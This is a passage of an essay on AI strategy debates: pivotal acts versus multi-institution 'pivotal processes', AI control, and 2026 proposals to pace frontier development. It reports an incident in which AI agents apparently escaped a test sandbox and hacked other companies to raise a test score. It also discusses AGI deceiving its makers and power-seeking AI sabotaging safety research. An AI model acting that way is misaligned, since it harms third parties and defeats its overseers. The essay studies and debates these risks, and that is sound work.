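One commenter found a contradiction in the argument. If the first owner to attack can win, a pivotal act must be feasible, because winning would include preventing others from building rivals. If nobody can win that way, there is less reason to fear the first attack. The author replied that an act can succeed and still be difficult and bloody, so decent people may keep putting it off until someone worse acts. This resolves the contradiction but partly concedes the point, because it implies that at least one owner could act alone.

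Another commenter denied that the world favours attackers so heavily, calling biotechnology the nearest example, and wasn't convinced that other fields were similar. A third expected superhuman advisers to warn their owners that a struggle for supremacy would probably end in disaster and to point out cooperative alternatives. That could help with owners who want to survive and prosper, but it wouldn't stop one who wanted to attack anyway.

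The post noted that humanity has survived with nine nuclear powers, and one commenter thought that more powers might strengthen deterrence, because an aggressor would have to face all the others. But deterrence works only if the attacker expects to suffer, and the author feared that AGI might let one side win without being destroyed in return. AGI might also spread much more widely than nuclear weapons have.

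Someone else doubted that governments and the public would stand by while AI transformed the economy, expecting the visible upheaval of a gradual takeoff to shift opinion long before AGI became widespread. The author agreed that people would notice, but thought the argument required only that they make some bad decisions, which people do constantly.

None of the replies persuaded the author that a world with many AGI owners would be safe for long. A handful of governments might manage this for a while, but not indefinitely without a new way of cooperating. The author's remaining hope was that the first people to talk to a superhuman AGI would see the danger, agree on a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits with other countries and use their AGI to enforce the agreement with as little force as possible. This would still be a pivotal act, performed by a group of governments after AGI arrived.

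### The time defenders need

All these disagreements are about whether defenders can keep up with the least careful developer, which might lose control of its AI or deliberately misuse it. Suppose careful developers reach some dangerous ability first, and the least careful one reaches it six months later. If defenders need four months to find a protection and another eight to get it installed everywhere, the world lacks adequate protection for six months. If the least careful developer is instead two years behind, the defenders finish a year before it catches up.

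A gradual takeoff lets defenders begin earlier, because they can practise on weaker versions of each danger. But it also tends to keep projects close together in capability, and the least careful developer may be close behind the leader. Whether anyone needs to perform a pivotal act therefore depends not only on how gradually AI improves, but also on how far behind the least careful developer is, how quickly defences spread, and whether some attacks have no defence.

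## What is wrong with one project acting alone, at any speed of takeoff?

Even if somebody has to stop the least careful developer, a single AI project may be the wrong one to do it. Andrew Critch argued this in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, published in April 2022, shortly before *AGI Ruin*. He criticised plans to build or support an institution that would use AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force. By force he meant anything that violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication, so a mass propaganda campaign counts even if it hurts nobody. His objections don't depend on how fast AI improves.

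People who call a pivotal act illegitimate can be unclear about what they mean. Their objection may be moral, that nobody gave the project the right to act; strategic, that the plan makes other people behave more dangerously; or practical, that somebody would stop it. Critch first wrote about "legitimate" regulation, and a commenter complained that the word blurred several claims together. Someone who calls a new Covid test illegitimate, for example, might mean that it doesn't work, that the regulator hasn't approved it, or that their boss won't let them build it. Critch called this his favourite piece of feedback and removed the word.

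### What the intention does to a project

Critch first argues that planning to shut down all other projects does strategic damage long before anyone has an AGI. A project with this plan has to hire people who will adopt, or at least tolerate, a very hostile attitude to the rest of the world. They will find it hard to cooperate in good faith with other institutions, which will stop wanting to work with them. As the team grows, its members will know each other less well, and some will leave for rival employers. The team may start to see a new recruit who expresses an opinion common outside the project as a future traitor.

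If the team gets a powerful technology, its members will want to use it before competitors can stop them or prepare a defence. This is probably the most serious problem on Critch's list. MIRI wanted everyone in charge of an adequate project to accept that they might have to abandon it, but a team recruited to act decisively may contain few people willing to wait.

These are predictions, and Critch doesn't give an example of a project that suffered in this way. He comes closest in a later essay, *Intergenerational trauma impeding cooperative existential safety efforts*, which draws on conversations with about 100 people who had worried about AI before it was fashionable. He says small groups of these people and their younger followers had become hostile to outsiders and to each other. This is some evidence for his view, but it consists of one person's impressions.

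Planning a pivotal act creates mistrust and haste whether or not the project ever gets a chance to act. Suppose, for illustration, that the project has a 2% chance of being able to perform the act, and that the act would raise humanity's chance of survival by 30 percentage points. The plan then adds 0.6 points on average, so it does more harm than good if the mistrust and haste lower the chance of survival by one point. If the project had a 20% chance of being able to act, the average gain would be 6 points, which could easily outweigh the same harm. Critch's objection therefore applies at any speed of takeoff, but it matters more in a gradual one, where a lone project is less likely to be able to act.

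One critic replied that the important comparison was between acting alone and getting governments to act together. He thought that aiming to act alone made success several orders of magnitude more likely, which would outweigh any hostile reaction. He was right that Critch had listed the problems of acting alone without weighing them against the problems of getting governments to cooperate, but he didn't support his own estimate.

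A project that renounces pivotal acts is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but this doesn't necessarily make disaster less likely overall. A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* gave the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which blocked Covid tests early in the pandemic. This prevented harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing did far more harm. The commenter also objected to treating pivotal acts as villainous, arguing that if there is even a 10% chance that humanity will need one, people should discuss the options carefully for years rather than risk having to improvise at the last minute. This is a good reason to talk openly about pivotal acts, but it doesn't justify founding a company to perform one.

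### The step from danger to force

Critch had heard the same argument for pivotal acts from dozens of people. Some were joking, but at least a dozen meant it:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it extremely carefully.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that causes extinction.
3. Therefore the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware.

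He accepts the first two steps, except that he would write "the world allows" in the second. He rejects the third because a group that has AGI doesn't have to shut down the others by itself. Before it gets that far, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who hadn't believed in them. Those outsiders can then help regulate AI, so the group doesn't have to make every decision alone.

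A commenter denied that proponents were committing a fallacy. The commenter argued that most organisations don't share proponents' fear of extinction, and that telling proponents that preventing it is the United Nations' job is useless if they can't make the United Nations care. "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," the commenter wrote. But the commenter agreed with Critch that advocating aggressive action does harm.

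The argument also needs the premises that nobody else will act in time and that the group's own attempt is more likely to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one. Critch is right that step 3 doesn't follow without them, and the commenter is right that proponents believe the first. They say much less about the second, although Yudkowsky was willing to accept almost even odds that the AGI would kill more than a billion people.

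Pessimists often support the first premise by citing gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new abilities and sometimes makes them more dangerous. One critic of Critch's post noted that governments had seen frightening demonstrations of this research and had plenty of ideas for regulating it, but hadn't banned it. He thought AI would be even harder to control, because everyone knows what a plague looks like and there is much more money in AI. Yudkowsky told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, since that should be far easier.

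The comparison soon looked weaker. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, a much more drastic step than it had taken against dangerous pathogen research. About a year after his comment, the critic conceded that the world had moved slightly closer to stopping work on more capable AI. But the controls were meant to hold back a rival country, so while they show that governments will take costly action over AI, they don't show that governments will take the right action.

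Critch knew at least 30 people who had given up on mainstream institutions after being ignored or mocked. He thinks many pessimists like them wrongly assumed that the reaction they got in past circumstances was permanent. The danger becomes easier to explain as AI improves, so people who once dismissed it may later listen.

Commenters disagreed about whether this pessimism came from bias or experience. One thought that most people start out hoping to change large institutions and then learn how hard it is, and cited Covid as further evidence. Another had found it easier than expected during Covid to get governments to do somewhat more sensible things. A third complained that the field had hardly tried to persuade anyone, estimating that about 90% of its money and labour had gone into MIRI and similar research groups. This commenter did not consider a hundred people separately giving talks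 at their own institutions a serious campaign.

A more useful reply distinguished caring about AI risk from understanding it. Being ignored for 20 years is weak evidence about whether people will start to care, since opinion can change quickly, but stronger evidence about whether they will accept counterintuitive arguments that haven't yet become respectable. The demonstrations Critch has in mind could convince officials that AI is powerful, but it would be harder to convince them that a system might be dangerous even if it behaves well in every test.

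Another commenter on Critch's April post thought that any realistic plan would need both technical and political ability, and that a project with less of one would need more of the other. A sudden shock can change officials' priorities, though it won't make them cleverer. For example, someone who already knew the FDA's staff and had factories and trial designs ready before Covid could have got a vaccine approved much faster. If this is right, people who are pessimistic about politics should start preparing for the political work earlier.

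### Who should control the off switch?

Critch isn't opposed to emergency shutdowns as such. He distinguishes between two ideas:

- **Idea A:** Humanity should develop ways to disable AI hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI escaping onto the internet or a country developing one recklessly.
- **Idea B:** The teams that develop AGI should be the ones planning to build those capabilities.

He supports Idea A because disabling hardware does much less damage than explosives or brainwashing. He rejects Idea B partly because the AGI might be deceiving its makers, and letting a deceptive AGI carry out or even design such a large intervention would be extremely risky.

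Yudkowsky thought Idea A was impossible in practice. Whoever can switch off any dangerous AI must also be able to find it, which means monitoring an enormous number of computers. Giving this job to a public body separates the people who build AI from those who can shut it down, though it doesn't reduce the power involved. A developer that controlled the off switch would be judging its own competitors, and nobody could use the switch against the developer.

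Critch also expects Idea B to make companies race harder. If the winner is going to stop everyone else, a company has to win to keep any control over the future or have its approach to alignment used. Staff who change jobs will reveal the plan to rivals, who may then fear for their property and even their physical safety.

A simple model shows how the prospect of a pivotal act could encourage racing. Suppose that any project that builds AGI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A project values a good outcome at 100 if its own AGI comes first, 80 if its rival's does, and a catastrophe at 0. One project is already racing, and an equally capable one is deciding whether to join:

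| What happens after the first safe AGI | Value of holding back | Value of joining the race |
|---|---|---|
| The winner stops the loser | 0.8 × 80 = 64 | 0.8 × 90 = 72 |
| The loser builds its AGI too | 0.8 × 80 = 64 | 0.8 × 0.8 × 90 = 57.6 |

Expecting a pivotal act removes one reason for a second project to stay out of the race. If the winner will stop the loser, only one AGI ever gets built, so joining doesn't add to the danger. Without a pivotal act, the loser would build its AGI too, so joining would add a second 20% risk and the project would do better to hold back.

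In the same model, a successful act could also help. Suppose competition leads both projects to hurry, which raises the risk from each to 25%. The second project will still join if it expects the winner to stop the loser, because joining is worth 67.5. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe then falls from 80% to 75%. But if both projects would have raced anyway, that chance would be only 56% without a pivotal act, so the act raises it by 19 points.

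One of Critch's readers thought that companies would race anyway, because they already had more than enough reasons to. Critch's own account supports this, since OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were competing even though, to his relief, they didn't seem to favour pivotal acts. His argument about racing is weaker than his argument about fear, because companies have little reason to fear sabotage unless somebody is planning it.

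### A power that states would not tolerate

Christiano raises a related objection as the sixth disagreement in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. Many of Yudkowsky's examples require a laboratory to gain a decisive strategic advantage and then use it for a limited purpose, such as restricting powerful computers. But a laboratory with that much power could dictate a new world order, and states would be right to see it as a threat to their existence.

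This makes the plan harder to carry out as well as harder to justify. Even if the laboratory promises to do only one thing, states have to consider everything it could do. They can also intervene before the laboratory finishes, and if Critch is right about staff turnover, they will probably discover the plan in time to do so.

A very intelligent AI wouldn't necessarily solve this problem. One engineer who commented on Critch's post estimated that, on past projects, devising a solution had taken less than 1% of the effort, and building, testing and fixing it had taken the rest. Any act that required new machinery would involve suppliers, contractors and months of waiting for parts, and any of these people might talk.

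Christiano also thinks that anyone who prefers this route to ordinary political influence must be extremely confident about how governments will behave, and he doubts that Yudkowsky knows enough about government to justify such confidence. This objection is strong against a private laboratory but weaker against a project that a powerful state already supports, although other states would still feel threatened.

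### Leaving the future to others

Nate Soares tries to answer the moral objection without giving up on pivotal acts. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), he agrees that a small group must not directly decide humanity's future. He argues that it would have been a tragedy if the Romans had made their morals permanent, and that the same is true of any company, government or nation today. He concludes that the group should end the acute risk period and then hand the larger decisions to some healthy process that leaves room for moral progress. Soares would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration to manage the whole transition. Since there isn't one, he thinks the task falls to whoever is in a position to act.

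One commenter answered that nobody yet knew whether such a collaboration was feasible. Rob Bensinger replied that most hopes for governance seemed to require about 50 years of experience with human-level AI. He expected that humans would no longer be able to keep up only one to five years after AI first matched top human scientists.

The commenter thought 50 years was too pessimistic. Strategists developed the main ideas of nuclear deterrence around 1960, and the superpowers reached an arms control agreement in 1972. Britain proposed the biological weapons treaty in 1968, and countries signed it in 1972. New START, a later nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, took about two years.

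Two to four years might be quick enough if Bensinger's window lasts five years, but not if it lasts one. The fastest treaties are also unusually favourable examples. The biological weapons treaty had no verification provisions, and New START built on earlier treaties between the same two powers. So although the objections to acting alone apply at any takeoff speed, the best excuse for overriding them, that there is no time to ask anyone else, is much easier to argue if takeoff is fast.

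Soares is fairly confident that a group could hand over power well, because science has a good record of solving difficult problems and humanity could take its time once nobody was about to destroy the world. He also says that alignment researchers have thought about the handover for years. He expects any group that can end the acute risk period safely to be unusually competent and sane, and therefore more likely to want to give up control.

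The last reason is the weakest, because a talent for building safe AI doesn't imply a willingness to give up power, and the people in charge at the end may not be the ones who solved alignment. Soares also guesses that an AI acting on his own idealised wishes would do much the same as one acting on everyone's, but other people can't check this, even if he is right. Hanson's objection to one group dividing up the future, however fairly, applies here too.

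A critic of the essay argued that no process for shaping the future is neutral, because there are many ways to let values develop, most of them bad, and whoever chooses one influences which values result. Bensinger answered that the aim was only to avoid favouring the group's present values over those of everyone else, including people's future values. This is a reasonable aim for the distant future, but it doesn't settle who governs in the meantime. Somebody would have to decide which computers to allow, what to do about people who disobey, and when the emergency was over.

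A project that had disabled everyone else's AI would have no outside supervision, and it would have to stay in place to prevent anyone from starting again. Bensinger has compared the situation to a fire, which people should put out before they hold a vote. But a fire brigade works under laws that other people made, officials can dismiss members who abuse their powers, and the brigade leaves when the fire is out.

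The moral objection shows that good intentions are not enough, though not that letting everyone die would be better than saving them without permission. Other people need some way to stop the group if it exceeds its purpose or refuses to hand over power. The group would have to set up those checks before it acted, while other institutions were still strong enough to enforce them, and it would then no longer be acting alone.

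## Can many institutions achieve the same result together?

A group that accepts outside checks before it acts is already sharing the job of making the world safe. Andrew Critch took this idea further in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, published in June 2022, shortly after *AGI Ruin*. He still wanted humanity to change course substantially, but he opposed trying to get the whole change from a single person, institution or AI system.

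### The outcome without the act

Critch separates the pivotal outcome from the way people reach it. His example of an outcome is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes far more secure, and a network of installations can physically shut down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. If one institution built this and imposed it on everyone else, that would be a pivotal act. If several states and companies each supplied a part, with some designing the equipment and others installing it in their own territory, Critch would call it a pivotal process, though the world could end up in the same state.

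He claims that a process is safer than an act because it can happen piece by piece, without changing the whole world at once. He also claims that it is easier, because nobody alarms others by planning to transform the world alone, and no laboratory has to recruit people willing to do that. He had raised these points in April as objections to acting alone.

Critch leaves open whether a process will succeed. He says it involves "a ton of coordination problems" that humanity may not solve, and concedes that getting many actors to produce a result is usually harder than getting one to. He also asks readers to assume, for the sake of argument, that the immune system would be enough to make the world safe, since the idea would need far more detail before anyone could judge whether it would be.

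Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that there are no weak pivotal acts, because anything able to stop every dangerous AGI must itself be dangerous. Yudkowsky concludes that a project will have to build and align such a thing, while Critch concludes that nobody should try to do so alone. Sharing the work doesn't make the immune system less powerful, but it means that more people have to make the same mistake, or agree to the same abuse, before the system does great harm.

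### What do Yudkowsky's replies establish?

Yudkowsky began by asking what "way more secure" meant, and whether Critch had in mind superhuman AIs rewriting the world's software until nobody could hack it, even by exploiting physical faults in the chips. If so, the process would need much the same powerful, aligned AI as a pivotal act. He complained more generally that vague proposals sound less frightening than they are. Critch had not yet offered anything specific enough to compare with burning all GPUs, but it doesn't follow that a specific version would be just as bad.

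One reader who knew a lot about hardware argued that engineers can already build effectively unhackable systems without superhuman help, provided that the systems run fixed code and have very few outside connections. Another replied that a detector of rogue AI could not meet these conditions, because it would have to take in enormous amounts of data, recognise something that nobody yet knows how to recognise, and accept regular software updates, all of which give an intruder ways in.

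The hardware specialist also doubted that the detector could distinguish a rogue AI from human hackers or a foreign intelligence agency, and asked what it would do if the suspected AI were in China or Russia and the shutdown equipment belonged to the United States. A false alarm could then mean an attack on another country's territory. Detection and shutdown are therefore the most frightening parts of the immune system, and Critch had described them in half a sentence.

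Yudkowsky also argued that a worldwide monitoring system needs coercion. He asked who would run the "global dictatorship" in charge of it, what violence it would use against countries that refused to have their computers monitored, and how anyone could be sure it would stay friendly to its citizens. He assumed part of what he needed to show by calling it a dictatorship, because Critch had described several states acting in their own jurisdictions. But his question about refusal is a good one, because a country that keeps inspectors out can shelter the kind of AI the system is supposed to stop.

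How much this matters depends on how many countries can refuse before the process fails. Suppose eight countries each have an independent 80% chance of agreeing. If all eight have to agree, the chance of success is 17%. If any six are enough, it is about 80%. Better computer security is like the second case, since each country that repairs its systems makes it harder for a rogue AI to spread. Preventing anyone from building a dangerous AGI is more like the first, so the other countries would have to pressure any that refused. Yudkowsky's reply therefore shows that at least part of the outcome requires coercion, but not that a single actor has to do the coercing. A coalition of states can apply sanctions or insist on inspections, and its members can withdraw if the others start to abuse their power.

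Yudkowsky's challenge to get gain-of-function research banned first was a reply to Critch's earlier post, but it applies just as well to a pivotal process. People who rely on governments to control AGI have to explain why AI will be different from gain-of-function research. But governments' poor record doesn't make a pivotal act the better choice, because Yudkowsky himself couldn't see how a project would realistically get into a position to carry one out.

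In a long exchange under Critch's post about whether to pursue a pivotal act or a pivotal process, a defender of pivotal acts welcomed the idea of a process but didn't want people to rule out acts in advance. The defender thought that a plan with more parts has more ways to fail, and that extra steps would slow down the most careful projects when they were short of time, while careless ones carried on.

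A critic replied that the search for pivotal acts makes people overlook gradual changes, such as a measure that persuades 20% of AI developers to take safety seriously each year. If it kept persuading the same share of those not yet persuaded, about a third of developers would still be careless after five years, and about 11% after ten. This would be an enormous improvement, but the world would still need protection from the remaining 11%.

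The critic thought the disagreement came from assumptions about continuity, and that people who expect AI to change abruptly also expect any rescue to be abrupt. The defender denied reasoning from a general belief in sudden change. In the defender's view, only some things change suddenly, and AGI would arrive suddenly because it would involve new kinds of thinking that the AI of 2022 lacked. Both accounts could be partly right, and in both, expectations about AI progress affect which plans look worth considering.

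### Karnofsky's company and agency

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described the dilemma of a developer that could cause a catastrophe by moving too fast, or let somebody less cautious build powerful AI first by moving too slowly (*Racing through a minefield*, 2022). His longer essay, *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* (2022), follows two imaginary organisations through this dilemma. Magma is an AI company that expects to be able to build world-changing AI within a year. IAIA is an agency that tracks such projects and tries to stop dangerous ones, and could be anything from a private nonprofit to a body created by treaty.

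Karnofsky divides their work into three phases:

1. **Before anyone has AI that is both powerful and aligned.** Magma works on alignment, protects its systems from theft, and makes deals with other companies, perhaps even mergers, to reduce the pressure to race. It also publishes evidence about how dangerous AI is and which safety methods work. IAIA monitors companies and spreads good practice. Both share the most sensitive information only with careful developers.
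2. **Once Magma has such AI, while others might still deploy dangerous systems.** Magma and IAIA work with governments to use the aligned AI for defence and deterrence. Magma makes its alignment methods cheaper and easier for others to adopt, and keeps improving its own systems so that the safe ones stay ahead.
3. **Once the risk from misaligned AI is very low.** The main danger is now people misusing AI that obeys them, and attention turns to making humanity more capable and more concerned with the good of all.

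If the measures in the second phase aren't enough, IAIA asks governments to clamp down on AI development, by force if necessary. Karnofsky's process therefore includes the coercion that Yudkowsky had said such a process would need. But in *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* governments do the coercing, on the advice of an agency that gets its influence mainly from people's respect for its judgement. Karnofsky also considers letting Magma deploy AI that might be catastrophically misaligned, if others are about to deploy something worse. He calls this a true last resort, because each developer will be biased towards thinking that the world is better off if it goes first.

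Karnofsky assumes that his two organisations are competent, mean well and trust each other, which makes their task easier. He also assumes that Magma has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy comparable AI. A gradual takeoff may not give any company such a lead, but his plan depends mainly on careful developers being collectively ahead of dangerous ones, which can be true even when no single company is ahead. Suppose that five careful companies keep overtaking each other while the most reckless developer stays a year behind them all. None of the five could perform a pivotal act, but together they would have a year to prepare for the reckless developer.

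### Carlsmith's thousand cuts

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith puts less weight on particular institutions and more on the work that AI can do. In *AI for AI safety* (March 2025), he names three abilities that this work could strengthen: developing more capable AI safely ("safety progress"), telling how dangerous the next step would be ("risk evaluation"), and holding back when safety requires it ("capability restraint"). AI can help with all three, for example by running alignment experiments, forecasting risks, or designing ways for rivals to verify that they are all keeping an agreement.

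Better AI also speeds up the development of still better AI. Carlsmith wants safety work to outpace or restrain this acceleration. He thinks the necessary improvements could come from a very large number of undramatic actions by many people and AI systems, which he calls a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts".

His plan depends on a "sweet spot", in which AI is capable enough to improve the world's defences radically but can't yet overpower humanity. The plan has five steps:

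1. Reach the sweet spot.
2. Stay there for as long as possible.
3. Get the AIs to do the safety work they are capable of.
4. Do an enormous amount of it.
5. Hope that the situation is then much better.

Early security work can widen the sweet spot, because an AI that could take over a poorly defended world might be harmless in a well-defended one. This can leave more time for later work.

Carlsmith takes several objections seriously. People may be unable to tell whether an AI's safety research is any good. A power-seeking AI may sabotage that research while working honestly on everything else. There may also be no stage at which AI is capable enough to help but not capable enough to take over. Even if the plan works in principle, companies may spend too little on it, or AI may be able to speed up AI development well before it can do useful safety research.

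A commenter pointed out that Carlsmith's basic model compares how capable one developer's AI is with how capable it could safely be, but humanity's survival depends on that comparison for every developer. Carlsmith replied that he had discussed the importance of multiple actors in an earlier essay and deliberately kept the model simple. But the simplification leaves out the hardest part. Careful developers may make many useful contributions, but those contributions help only if they also stop, protect against or win over the careless developers.

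### Time and visible evidence

A lone project could in theory complete a pivotal act before anyone else understood what was happening, but a process involving many institutions needs the agreement of people who don't yet believe in the danger. A fast takeoff gives those people no visible evidence to convince them, and no time afterwards to negotiate, pass laws and build whatever they have agreed on.

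An incident in 2026 shows how evidence can change minds. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, trying to get a better score on a security test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading advocate of fast progress, said the incident had forced the company to pause its own model training. He later said it might be necessary to pace AI development to give society time to protect itself.

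Dario Amodei, the head of its rival Anthropic, called for slower progress two months later. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, named the same incident as one of his two reasons. He thought a more capable group of equally misaligned agents could have done catastrophic damage. He wrote that he had seen little point in slowing down in 2023 because models then couldn't deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

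This is roughly the change Critch had hoped for, although it began with an accident and the people who changed their minds were already running AI companies. Amodei's other reason is his claim that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps build the next generation. That is less encouraging for a gradual process, because convincing evidence may arrive when little time is left to act on it.

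Carlsmith thinks slowing down within the sweet spot is more valuable than slowing down earlier, because capable AIs can use the time for safety research. But slowing down earlier gives people practice in working together, and he thinks outsiders are right to distrust anyone who rushes toward dangerous AI while promising to slow down at the last moment.

Even people who believe in the danger may keep racing because they expect others to. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that this isn't necessarily a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. He imagines two countries. If one builds superintelligence first, it puts the risk of extinction at 50%. It puts the risk at 60% if its rival is first, and at only 10% if neither rushes. To complete the example, suppose that a country values a future it leads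 at 100, a future its rival leads at 60, a shared future at 80 and extinction at 0, and that if both rush, each is equally likely to finish first:

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Country goes slowly** | 0.9 × 80 = 72 | 0.4 × 60 = 24 |
| **Country rushes** | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | (50 + 24) / 2 = 37 |

The country does best by copying its rival. If the rival sees things the same way, going slowly is stable once both expect it, and so is racing. Agreements and inspections can help each country expect the other to go slowly. But the table applies only to countries that believe in the danger. A country that thinks the risk of extinction is close to zero will race whatever the other does.

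Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, also rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma. The interviewer Robert Wiblin reports that in 2025 Karnofsky disputed the common view that everyone wishes they could slow down but feels forced to race. If some developers want to go fast, an offer to slow down together won't be enough, and they will have to be persuaded or compelled.

### What the proposals of 2026 would supply

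A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 of them signed. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes their central request, that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that they wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, and weren't asking for an immediate slowdown.

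The letter adds political support from people who know the technology well and whose employers profit from it. OpenAI backed it in a statement, saying that the world may at some point need to pace AI. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that without early groundwork, companies and governments will either fail to coordinate or have to do so by much worse means. The letter leaves the difficult part open, since somebody still has to invent the tools, decide what would justify using them, and get other countries to accept them.

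The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published a much more ambitious plan the same month, which aims to delay superintelligence to 2040. One of the plan's six authors is Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2019 imagined a single project using its lead to help the United Nations enforce a ban. He and his colleagues now want the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown", according to Axios' *First look*. Companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and in the open instead of racing in secret. They would disclose everything except their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, so that outsiders could check their work.

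This plan would give a process what it most needs, which is time and a way for each side to see what the other is doing. The last stage of development would take perhaps a decade instead of a year. Spreading power over more companies and countries also partly answers the objection to one group deciding for everyone, but it increases the number of developers who have to stay careful. The plan lacks governments willing to adopt it, though Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right policy even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen. Verification also only reveals cheating, so the participants would still have to agree on what to do to a country that cheated.

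Amodei's proposals are more modest. In September he suggested that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic countries and their companies coordinate, and that they then seek as much agreement as possible with authoritarian governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) turns these suggestions into five principles for US legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the most advanced models. He rejects a halt to development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

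Anthropic has begun to follow some of these principles voluntarily. Evaluators have started work inside the company, which will wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research on better AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) adds that the wait could grow longer. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

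In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 km/h when he ought to stop. Häggström assumes that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's AI. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to a year to a year and a half. Only the longer waits would provide anything like the extra year or two that Amodei says would greatly reduce the risk. These totals overstate the delay, because a company can keep improving its AI with older models while it waits.

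Amodei's evaluators would supply some of the verification that a process needs, and his speed limit would allow some time. Neither would give much protection against other developers while only Anthropic is bound by it. He hopes that competitors will copy good practices to attract staff and customers, and says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. This may well influence companies that compete for the same people, but the least careful developer may not be one of them. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception for his legislative proposals outside Anthropic. International coordination has barely begun, although Amodei welcomes a new hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other.

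Carlsmith is more hopeful about regulation within a country than about agreements between countries, because national governments can already make and enforce rules. He thinks it should be illegal for a company to take a step that could kill everyone unless a neutral third party has certified that it meets clear safety standards.

One pending US bill would achieve a small part of this result. In July the Massachusetts Senate approved a provision that would require independent testing of the most powerful models for catastrophic dangers. This would regularly produce outside evidence about the danger, which companies could no longer withhold by testing only in private. But a state law can't slow down development in China, and this one may never take effect. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) explains that the provision is part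 of a large economic development bill, and that the state's House of Representatives passed a version without it. Negotiators have been trying to reconcile the two versions since 30 July. If they don't finish by 5 January 2027, the bill will lapse.

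## Why did MIRI replace the aligned system with a treaty?

MIRI, the organisation most closely identified with pivotal acts, now also relies on governments. In 2017 it wanted a careful project to end the acute risk period with a limited AGI. Since 2024 it has asked governments to end that period by stopping everyone, including careful projects, from building superintelligence.

### The research that was meant to make AGI safe

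The 2017 plan needed an AGI that its makers could understand and align, and MIRI began a largely confidential research programme that year to look for a way to build one. Nate Soares, then its executive director, reported in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the programme had "largely failed". He had hoped to find foundations for AI that didn't depend on gradient descent, the method that trains today's systems by repeatedly making small adjustments to their internal numbers. Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the programme to keep it as their main work. Soares wasn't sure whether MIRI had carried out the idea badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong.

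MIRI's research was in trouble partly because it was too slow. Soares thought alignment researchers had to finish their work before AGI arrived, so they should drop any project that would take longer. MIRI's leaders were still pessimistic about most other researchers' approaches, so they did not adopt those either. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the old ideas, and the leaders looked for a new plan.

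This failure affected the last step of MIRI's 2017 reasoning, the step its own research was meant to help with. It didn't weaken the case that somebody had to end the acute risk period, because if nobody knows how to align an AGI, the world needs protection from AGI at least as much as before.

### Advice to the companies building AGI

MIRI kept recommending pivotal acts to others for at least two more years. In late 2022, Bensinger's *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* relayed a message from Yudkowsky and Soares, who disagreed with OpenAI's alignment plan but praised the company for publishing one. They challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish plans too. A reader asked what MIRI's own plan was.

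A member of MIRI's staff replied that the leading AI companies should aim for a pivotal act. Of the acts that would end the acute risk period, they should choose the one that was easiest to align, which would probably be the one that required the least ability from the AI. When it came to MIRI's own plan to solve alignment, the staff member said, "we don't currently have one". MIRI was funding any research that offered even a little hope, and would put everything it had into an idea that offered a significant amount, but it knew of none.

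Another reader objected to giving this advice to AI companies, arguing that a pivotal act takes a lot of good judgement and that people who push AI capabilities forward have shown bad judgement by doing so. MIRI itself had said in 2017 that no existing project was adequate. The advice makes more sense as a least bad option for companies that were going to build AGI anyway.

Bensinger had explained in October 2022 why he didn't look to governments instead. Commenting on *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (So8res, 2022), which Soares posted under his forum name, he listed three ways to stop AGI from spreading to people who would destroy the world with it:

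1. Use existing technology to restrict AGI indefinitely, for example with a lasting global ban on GPUs outside one central project, enforced by worldwide monitoring.
2. Use early AGI to restrict it.
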